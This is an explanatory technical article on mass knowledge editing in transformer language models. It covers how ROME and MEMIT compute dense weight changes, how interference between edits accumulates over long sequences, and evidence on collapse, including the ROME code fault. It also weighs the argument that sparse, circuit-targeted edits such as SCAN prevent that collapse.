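# Editing thousands of facts in a language model: why dense weight changes cause collapse and whether sparse, circuit-targeted edits prevent it

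## What knowledge editing is and how edits are tested

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a typical model continues with "basketball". An editing method changes the model to continue with "baseball" while leaving its answers about Kobe Bryant, or anything else, unchanged. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used this example when introducing MEMIT, now one of the standard methods.

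Editing a single fact this way is mostly a demonstration. The practical reason to edit models is that facts go out of date in large numbers. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from January 2021 and February 2023. After heavy filtering, they counted 32,875 facts whose values had been replaced and roughly 290,000 additions. A model trained before January 2021 is out of date on every replaced fact it learned. Retraining would fix this, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, still describe it as prohibitively expensive, whereas Meng and colleagues needed about seven and a half hours to write 10,000 facts with MEMIT. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, say an ideal method should handle thousands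 of facts, if not hundreds of thousands.

### The edit as a triple

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the old object $o$ with a new object $o^*$, and is written $(s, r, o \to o^*)$.

The triple format runs in one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. It also leaves out knowledge that does not fit a triple, such as how to carry out a procedure or a piece of mathematics.

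### Where a transformer keeps a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them instead of replacing them. The running total is the residual stream. For one token at layer $l$,

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

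where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is what the attention module adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Attention moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. Leaving out some normalisation, it computes

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,h)$$

The input matrix $W_{in}$ maps the vector to a larger one, typically with four times as many entries. The function $\sigma$ then sets many of these entries to zero or shrinks them, and the output matrix $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the original size.

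MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and for some years nobody had a good account of what they were for. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed one. Take row $i$ of the input matrix as a key $k_i$ and column $i$ of the output matrix as a value $v_i$. The MLP's output is then a weighted sum:

$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

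Each key measures how well the input matches a pattern, and a closer match adds more of the corresponding value to the stream. To test this, researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases that end in a time range.

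The evidence on values is thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the word that followed the key's best example up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but low for something called a "memory". In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every individual memory. A layer's output is therefore a blend of many memories, and the key-value reading does not mean that each fact has its own slot.

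Most editing methods use a coarser version of this idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method ROME, treats the output matrix $W_{out}$ alone as the memory. The key is the whole vector that enters $W_{out}$ and the value is the whole vector it returns, as is usual in work on editing. ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject ("Jordan"), because experiments on GPT-2 XL suggested that MLP layers at that position are decisive for recalling facts. An edit changes $W_{out}$ so that this key returns a new value while other keys return roughly what they did before. ROME, MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit solve for that change directly and make up the locate-then-edit family.

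### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

Locate-then-edit methods, fine-tuning, and methods such as MEND all change the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new facts, while in MEND and similar methods a second network learns to produce the weight changes. The edited model runs without extra parts, but every prompt passes through the altered matrices, including prompts unrelated to the edit.

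Weight-preserving methods keep the original model intact and store the edits elsewhere. SERAC holds them in an external memory, IKE writes them into the prompt, and GRACE keeps a table of replacement vectors for particular internal states. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduced LightEdit, which stores new facts as plain text, retrieves those relevant to a question, and lowers the probability of the old answer. Any method that applies an edit only to some prompts needs a trigger, a test run on each prompt to decide whether a stored edit applies. When the trigger stays off, the model behaves exactly as it did before editing, so an edit has no effect on a rephrased question that the trigger fails to recognise.

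### One batch, several batches, or one edit at a time

A method can put 4,096 facts into a model with a single weight change, which is called a batch edit. It can also make two or more changes in sequence, each starting from the weights the last one left, which is called sequential editing. For example, it could make four changes of 1,024 facts each, or 4,096 changes of one fact each. ROME can edit only one fact at a time, while MEMIT and EMMET can edit facts in batches. EMMET is a batched generalisation of ROME, and Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) used it to edit up to 10,000 facts at once in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*.

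Making many edits in sequence is harder than making one, and a test of a single edit cannot reveal why. Small off-target changes add up, and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones, as *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it worked well for 10 edits but was already degrading at 32.

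It is less clear whether a single very large batch works best. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, tried several ways of making 4,096 edits to Llama-3-8B and got their best overall scores from batches of 1,024. The single batch of 4,096 had the worst edit success, though it disturbed neighbouring facts less. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A single batch of 10,000 edits still worked, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits when applied in sequence. Liu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence here because Yoon and colleagues edited only one layer, tuned their settings at a batch size of 1,024 (which may well favour that size), and compared batch sizes on edit scores alone. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on a sentiment task unrelated to the edits,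 and found that accuracy fell in the sequential runs.

The phrase "1,000 sequential edits" is ambiguous for the same reason. In comparisons of methods, it often means ten batches of 100 for MEMIT but 1,000 separate steps for a method that makes one edit at a time.

### Three tests for an edit

Researchers score edits on test sets, and the most widely used is CounterFact. One of its records tests an edit meant to make the model say that Gazi University, which is in Ankara, has its headquarters in Glasgow.

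| Test | Other names | Example prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | reliability, edit success | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow |
| Generalisation | generality, paraphrase score | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow |
| Locality | specificity, neighbourhood score | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara |

Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation measures whether it also does so when the prompt is rephrased, and locality measures whether other facts stay unchanged.

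Papers differ on what counts as a successful edit. For Meng and colleagues, an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow succeeds if the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if a third city is more probable than both. Under this rule, unedited GPT-J already passes 15.2% of CounterFact's efficacy tests. It passes only 83.5% of the locality tests, so the baseline for locality is 83.5% rather than 100%. After one batch of 10,000 MEMIT edits, the same model scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on locality. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the new object must be the model's top answer. For locality, the top answer only has to match the unedited model's, whether or not it is correct. Percentages from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even when the column headings are the same.

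### The test sets

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false one to replace it. The new facts are deliberately false because a successful edit is weak evidence if the model had already partly learned the new answer. Meng and colleagues took the true facts from Wikidata and drew each new object from other facts with the same relation. Every record includes two rephrasings and ten neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts cover other subjects with the same relation and old object as the edited subject (other institutions in Ankara, in the Gazi case), because an imprecise edit is most likely to change those facts too.

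zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is an older set of questions with true answers. One record asks what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned, and the target is the correct year, 1958. Its locality test is a randomly chosen question on an unrelated subject, and this makes it blunt. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL cost about one point on zsRE's unrelated questions and nearly 38 points on CounterFact's neighbours. The question format causes trouble too. When Gupta and colleagues edited a fact through a zsRE question and then prompted the model with the beginning of a statement ("The architect of Villa Kampen is"), it failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time.

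Ammar Khodja and colleagues built WikiFactDiff from their two copies of Wikidata. They objected that the earlier datasets contain changes nobody would want, such as moving Albert Einstein from physics to biology, which leaves it unclear what should happen to E=mc². This objection applies much more to CounterFact than to zsRE, whose targets are true. The full WikiFactDiff dataset has about 327,000 updates, but most add a fact or a whole new entity, and existing editing methods could only replace one object with another. A reduced set for comparing those methods has 10,412 replacements, with fewer of the very common updates to population figures.

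### Testing the rest of the model

None of these scores measures general ability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edits. Gupta and colleagues measured it with four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: judging the sentiment of a sentence, spotting paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Liu and colleagues used six harder benchmarks in the SCAN paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems. The other four (ARC, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and SciQ) test science knowledge and common sense.

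These tests are needed because edit scores can miss severe damage to a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to each of five combinations of model and method, using published settings. Three of the five fell to chance level on MMLU. One of them, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, dropped from 0.6275 to 0.2750, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal in all three.

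### The argument for sparse editing

Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the dense edits that existing methods make. These edits change nearly every entry of a weight matrix, although only a tiny fraction of the entries, they argue, matter for any one fact. They say the unnecessary changes damage unrelated knowledge, and the damage accumulates over a long sequence of edits until the model collapses. Their method, SCAN, looks for a fact's circuit, the small set of connected internal components that produces the answer, and intervenes only there. Each of the argument's three premises needs its own evidence.

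1. Long sequences of edits damage a model's general ability. Gupta and colleagues observed this directly with ROME and MEMIT: a slow decline, then an abrupt one.
2. The damage comes from the density of the edits. This is a claim about cause, and the decline alone does not establish it. A single batch of 10,000 MEMIT edits is dense too, yet the model survives it.
3. Sparse edits aimed at a fact's circuit avoid the damage. SCAN's results are the main evidence, but SCAN also leaves the original weights untouched and applies its edits through a trigger, and either of those could protect a model without any help from sparsity.

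## How a dense edit rewrites a weight matrix

The argument for sparse editing is that dense weight changes cause collapse, so it helps to know what a dense edit does to a matrix and how much of the damage follows from arithmetic alone. Locate-then-edit methods are the easiest to examine because they have an explicit formula for the weight change. They choose a layer, compute the key for the subject, search for a value that makes the model give the new answer, and then solve for the weight change that maps this key to this value.

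### Choosing the layer

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing, an experiment that runs the model three times on one prompt. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the first, clean run, the researchers record every internal vector. In the second, corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third run, they keep the same noise but restore one recorded vector, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries much of what the model needs to recall the fact.

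Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, which is why ROME edits an MLP.

The evidence for a single layer is weaker. The figures for MLP and attention come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring one MLP output usually had a negligible effect. ROME still edits just one layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL), on the conjecture that any of the middle layers could store the fact equally well. The last token is also not always decisive. The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric".

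Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) note in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that some later researchers skip tracing and try every layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit.

### The key and the target value

The key $k_*$, taken at the subject's last token, varies somewhat with the preceding text, so ROME places twenty short random openings before the subject and averages the resulting keys.

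A transformer processes text from left to right, so the key at "Jordan" contains no information about the words that follow. This layer receives much the same key whether the prompt is about Michael Jordan's sport or his birthplace. The new value therefore has to encode both the changed fact and everything else the layer supplies about him.

ROME finds that value by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly nudging numbers in whatever direction lowers an error. Here it nudges only the MLP's output vector $z$ at that one token and leaves the weights alone. Leaving out a weighting factor, the error is

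$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term, averaged over the random openings $x_j$, falls as the new object $o^*$ becomes more likely after the prompt $p$. The second term grows as the altered model's probabilities for continuing a prompt $p'$, such as "Michael Jordan is a", move away from the original model's. The result after at most 20 steps is the target value $v_*$.

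The second term does not always keep the subject intact. After one test edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Solving for the weight change

ROME now needs a new matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and changes the output for other keys as little as possible:

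$$\min_{\hat W}\; \mathbb{E}_k\,\|\hat W k - W k\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The average runs over keys from ordinary text. This is a standard least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$ is the key covariance (strictly, the uncentred covariance). It measures how strongly keys from ordinary text point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the change in terms of $\Lambda$, which the constraint then fixes.

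The factor $C^{-1}$ tilts the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. It cannot remove the disturbance entirely. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, and $C$ has an inverse only if the sampled keys span all 6,400 dimensions, as Gupta and colleagues point out in the EMMET paper. No direction is then completely free, so any change to the matrix must shift the output for some ordinary key. ROME makes the average squared disturbance as small as the constraint allows, and that minimum works out to

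$$\frac{\|v_* - Wk_*\|^2}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

which is above zero for every edit that changes anything. (AlphaEdit adds a projection that confines the change to directions existing knowledge barely uses.)

### A worked example

The formula is easiest to follow with $C = I$, the identity matrix, which treats all key directions alike. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, make the same simplification in their analysis. The change becomes

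$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_{new} - v_{old})\,k^T}{\|k\|^2}$$

Let $W$ be the 2-by-2 identity, which returns every key unchanged. We want the key $k = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose length is 1, to return $(0, 2)$. It currently returns $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the value must change by $(-0.6, 1.2)$. Multiplying this column by the key as a row gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 1.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & -0.48 \\ 0.72 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0.72 & 1.96 \end{pmatrix}$$

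The edit works: $\hat W k$ is exactly $(0, 2)$. All four entries have moved.

The key $(1, 0)$ stands for an unrelated fact. The edit changes its output from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.64, 0.72)$, a shift of $(-0.36, 0.72)$. This shift is the edit's value change, $(-0.6, 1.2)$, times 0.6, the overlap (dot product) of this key and the edited one. In general, an edit shifts another fact's output in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The key $(0.8, -0.6)$ is at right angles to the edited one, so the overlap is zero and its output does not change.

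The squared norm of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) has risen from 2 to 5. This is consistent with a recursion that Liu, Zhu and colleagues derive for how edits make weights grow.

Suppose that we notice the damage to $(1, 0)$ and repair it with a second edit that restores its old value. The second change is

$$\Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0 \\ -0.72 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1, 0)$ returns the right value again, but $(0.6, 0.8)$ now returns $(0.216, 1.568)$ instead of $(0, 2)$. The repair partly undid the first edit, again shifting the other key's output by 0.6 times the change it made to the output for its own key. The matrix with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 2.5)$ returns the right value for both keys. Solving for both facts together would find this matrix, but solving for them one after the other does not.

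### Many facts at once

MEMIT solves for a whole batch together, and it replaces ROME's strict constraint with a compromise. Place the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$. MEMIT minimises

$$\underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\,\|\hat W k - W k\|^2}_{\text{preservation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2}_{\text{memorisation}}$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta W = (V_1 - W K_1)\,K_1^T\,(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

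The preservation term penalises any change to the output for ordinary keys, and the memorisation term penalises any gap between the outputs for new facts and their targets. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. When Meng and colleagues varied it in the MEMIT paper, higher values protected neighbouring facts but weakened the edits, and the overall score was best at around 10,000.

For a single fact, MEMIT's change is ROME's change scaled down by the factor

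$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}{\lambda + k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ in the example, the factor is one half, so the output for the edited key would move halfway to its target, to $(0.3, 1.4)$. In practice, the two methods perform almost identically on single edits. Gupta and colleagues restricted both to one layer, using a more stable version of ROME, and tested them on 1,000 CounterFact facts. Both methods had a combined score of 92.34 on GPT-J.

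MEMIT normally also spreads each edit over several layers. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8, where tracing showed that MLPs matter most, so one batch of edits rewrites six matrices. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a target for the residual stream at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target. Because this change alters the keys at later layers, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. It continues this way up to layer 8, which closes the rest.

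Spreading an edit across several layers helps mostly with large batches. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT could edit a single layer successfully in batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, editing several layers worked better. On Llama-2-7B, the limit for one layer was 256 facts, and spreading the edit did not help.

### What "dense" means

An edit is dense if its weight change $\Delta W$ is non-zero in nearly every entry of the matrix it targets. Liu and colleagues use the word in much the same way in the SCAN paper.

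ROME's formula produces dense edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the change as a column vector times a row vector. Each entry is the product of one number from the column and one from the row, so it is zero only if one of those numbers is zero. The column comes from gradient descent, which rarely produces exact zeros. The row is $C^{-1}k_*$, where $k_*$ is the key. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ mixes the key's entries together, so even a key with many zeros generally gives a row without zeros. In GPT-2 XL, the column has 1,600 numbers and the row has 6,400, so one edit alters 10.24 million weights.

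Density is easily confused with high rank, large size and poor locality. Rank is the number of independent directions in a change. A ROME edit is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest any edit can have, yet it is still dense. A MEMIT batch of 100 facts has a rank of at most 100. Size is the norm of the change, and dividing every entry by a million would leave the edit just as dense. Locality concerns the model's answers rather than its weights.

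| | First edit, key (0.6, 0.8) | Second edit, key (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries changed | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rank of the change | 1 | 1 |
| Norm of the change | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Share of the value change that leaks into the other key | 60% | 60% |

The second edit leaves half the matrix unchanged but leaks in the same proportion as the first. In the leakage formula, leakage depends on the size of the value change and the overlap between keys, not on the number of altered entries. Sparsity can therefore help only if it reduces one of those two, and an argument for sparse editing has to explain how it would.

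Older editing methods also make dense changes, and their results vary widely. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that in plain fine-tuning, the gradient (the direction of the weight change) for one token is again a column times a row, where the column is the error signal at the layer's output and the row is the layer's input. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one MLP matrix of GPT-J on single CounterFact facts. Every edit worked, but the model kept only 10.3% of neighbouring facts, down from 83.0% before editing. When they limited how far any one weight could move, the model kept 78.6%, but the edit carried over to only 47.9% of rephrasings. With ROME, the model kept 78.9% of neighbouring facts and the edit carried over to 99.1% of rephrasings. All three methods make dense edits, so density alone does not determine how local a single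 edit is. The limit may not explain the whole gap between the two fine-tuning runs, because they also used different layers.

MEND starts from the same gradient. Mitchell and colleagues train a small network that takes in the gradient's column and row and returns a new pair, whose product becomes the edit. Handling two vectors instead of a full matrix keeps this network small enough to train. Its training rewards edits that carry over to rephrased questions and penalises any change in the model's output on an unrelated input. An edit takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL. However, the network learned from gradients of the original model, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MEND gradually loses its ability to edit as the weights move away from their original values. *HiEdit* (2026) develops the approach further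 for long sequences of edits.

### From one leak to thousands

A single leak usually does little harm. The overlap of 0.6 in the example is far larger than most real ones, since two random directions in 6,400 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/80. The edited layer's output is also one of many terms in the residual stream, so a small shift often leaves the top answer unchanged. After single ROME edits, GPT-2 XL's score on neighbouring facts, which are the most likely to have similar keys, fell from 78.1% to 75.4%.

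In a sequence, the leaks add up. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula to $n$ successive edits. The output for an unrelated key $k$ shifts by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{k^T u_i}{k_i^T u_i}\,\delta_i, \qquad u_i = C^{-1}k_i$$

where $k_i$ is the key of edit $i$, $\delta_i$ is the value change it made, and the fraction is the overlap of the two keys, now with $C$ restored. The same sum describes the damage to earlier edits, except that only later edits contribute to it. If all the overlaps were zero, a model could take any number of edits without loss.

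Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps between 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B, and found non-zero overlaps in every layer. Most were close to zero, and they averaged zero, but a few were very large. Larger models had a higher share near zero. In GPT-J's first layer, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap of 1.00, so an edit there that changed the poet Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change the dissident Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are related in meaning. I think spelling matters more, at least in the first layer, where the model has done little processing beyond reading the tokens. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00, and both end in ".1". MEMIT edits GPT-J from layer 3 upwards, so these extreme cases are weak evidence about the layers it changes.

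Hu and colleagues also argue that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and eventually ruins the model. Their measurements do not quite support proportional growth. If overlaps average zero and the leaks are otherwise independent, many leaks cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. Ten thousand leaks would add up to about 100 times a typical one, not 10,000 times. Proportional growth requires the leaks to point in a common direction, for instance because many edits change values in similar ways. The few very large overlaps could also do serious damage on their own. And the value changes $\delta_i$ need not stay the same size, because each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have altered.

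Experiments show damage building up. In a 2024 study of long editing sequences, Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, one fact at a time, with no subject repeated within a set. For a while nearly every new edit to GPT-J succeeded, but the model's score on neighbouring facts fell steadily and it slowly lost earlier edits. Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change lost earlier edits much faster, and MEND lost them almost at once.

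A model can survive a large batch of edits but not the same number made in sequence, partly because of which facts each solve takes into account. A MEMIT batch includes the keys of all its new facts, through the term $K_1K_1^T$, so it can balance them against one another. In the sequence that Hu and colleagues analyse, $C$ is estimated once from ordinary text and not updated, and nothing in the formula protects the facts edited earlier.

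## What collapse is and when it sets in

Edited models decline gradually for a while, as they would if leaks simply added up, but many then fail abruptly, sometimes within a single edit. Whether the first premise of the argument for sparse editing holds depends on how often this happens and after how many edits.

### Four kinds of loss

Papers use the word "collapse" for a mixture of four losses. A model can lose earlier edits, so that by step 500 it no longer gives the new answer for a fact changed at step 50. It can start giving wrong answers about neighbouring facts that nobody edited. It can lose general ability, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. And it can lose the capacity to take new edits.

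In a full collapse all four happen together, but before that point some often occur without the others. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J with a limit on the weight change, every new edit succeeded, yet at any moment the model retained only a handful of the earlier ones. Some scores also combine different losses. Efficacy measured right after each edit shows whether the model can still take edits, but efficacy measured over the whole list at the end of a sequence falls whether the edits never worked or the model later forgot them.

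### A slow decline, then a sudden one

The 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues is the founding work on this subject. It tests ROME on sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and also covers MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues also ran four GLUE tasks about every ten edits, with 200 examples of each.

Editing with ROME produced two phases. In the first, the model's scores on the four GLUE tasks, neighbouring facts and earlier edits fell gradually. In the second, which Gupta and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, the model abruptly lost the ability to do any of the four tasks, forgot almost all of its earlier edits, and new edits began to fail. The second phase began after about 100 edits in some samples and about 1,000 in others. The distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values grew slowly during the first phase and jumped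 when the second began.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. In a run of 2,000 single edits to GPT-J, the abrupt phase began after about 1,400 edits. Until then, the model kept its GLUE scores and forgot about a third as many edits as it did with ROME. GPT-2 XL did worse, losing the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its abrupt phase. With constrained fine-tuning, GLUE scores fell steadily, without a sudden drop. With MEND, they fell almost immediately.

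Gupta and colleagues tested whether ROME's sudden failures came from accumulated edits by taking each fact at which the model had broken down and applying it to a fresh copy as the first edit. The fresh copies broke down too, and the researchers named these facts disabling edits. On average, one disabling edit moved the layer's weights by a normalised distance of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times the 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ of an ordinary edit. When they ran the same test on MEMIT, the fact that had broken the model after a long sequence was harmless as a first edit, so MEMIT's abrupt phase did depend on the earlier edits.

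### The fault in ROME's code

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found that a single edit can disable a model. One ROME edit, which made Elon Musk the buyer of Twitter, left GPT-J unable to write coherent text. To find more cases, they made each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Most edits barely changed perplexity, but a few raised it into the thousands.

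Nothing in ROME's formula accounts for this. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to the published code, which did not implement the formula correctly. ROME is supposed to use one key throughout, the average $k_*$ over several random openings. The code used the average in some places and the key from the plain prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - W k_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

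With a single key, the denominator would be $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, a kind of squared length that is positive for any nonzero key. With two different keys, it becomes an overlap, which can be so close to zero that dividing by it makes the weight change enormous.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with measurements. The denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that ruined GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 for normal edits, while the numerator was about twice as large as usual. Together these imply a weight change about 500 times the normal size, roughly in line with the 400-fold difference in distance for disabling edits.

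Yang and colleagues also worked out why only certain facts trigger the fault. In nearly every case on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its key is quite unlike the keys of later tokens. The random openings move the subject out of first position, which is why the averaged key and the plain key differ so much for these facts. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B mostly avoid this problem because their tokenisers place a special marker at the start of every input. When the team removed the marker, these models collapsed as well.

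Using the averaged key everywhere removes the sudden failures. Among the facts that had made GPT-J collapse, the worst perplexity after an edit dropped from 25,909 to 51.8, close to the unedited model's 49.0. However, the corrected method's efficacy on these facts was only 31% on GPT-J and 5% on GPT-2 XL, because the test prompt begins with the subject, which produces the unusual first-token key that the edit no longer matches. Placing a random opening before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% on both models.

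The corrected code also shows how much of the damage in long sequences of edits came from the fault. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues made the same 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J twice, once with a fresh model for each edit and once with all the edits applied in sequence to one model.

| ROME on GPT-J, 5,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
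| Original code, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Corrected code, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Corrected code, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

With the corrected code, the model still retains nearly all its edits at the end of the sequence, but locality is 21 points lower than with separate edits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that general ability also still declines at scale. The gradual phase is therefore real, but a software fault largely caused the abrupt phase in the original ROME experiments. The abrupt phase began whenever a bad fact came up in a randomly ordered list, so the range of 100 to 1,000 edits does not measure how many edits a model can hold. MEMIT's breakdown after 1,400 edits is better evidence for the premise, since no single fact explains it.

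### Harm to general ability beyond ROME

Four GLUE tasks are a narrow test of general ability. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported a broader test at about the same time. It applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B and measured eight abilities: arithmetic reasoning, inference between sentences, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, recognising names, and sentiment. With ROME, the scores fluctuated but trended downwards as edits accumulated.

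Single edits that disable a model probably do not explain this decline. Gu and colleagues took their edits from zsRE, and when Yang and colleagues tested zsRE edits individually on GPT-J, none ruined the model. This is to be expected, because zsRE questions seldom begin with their subject.

KN (short for "knowledge neurons") is a method that finds the individual neurons most strongly linked to a fact and changes only those. A single KN edit reduced the scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero, even though it altered less than 1% of the model's parameters. This is evidence against the argument that density causes collapse, since KN's edits are sparse.

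Gu and colleagues also found that a single batch edit with MEND or MEMIT usually did more harm when it contained more facts. They attribute the harm to edits changing the weights too much and overfitting the new facts. Their proposed remedy, RECT, discards part of each weight change.

### Collapse points reported in 2026

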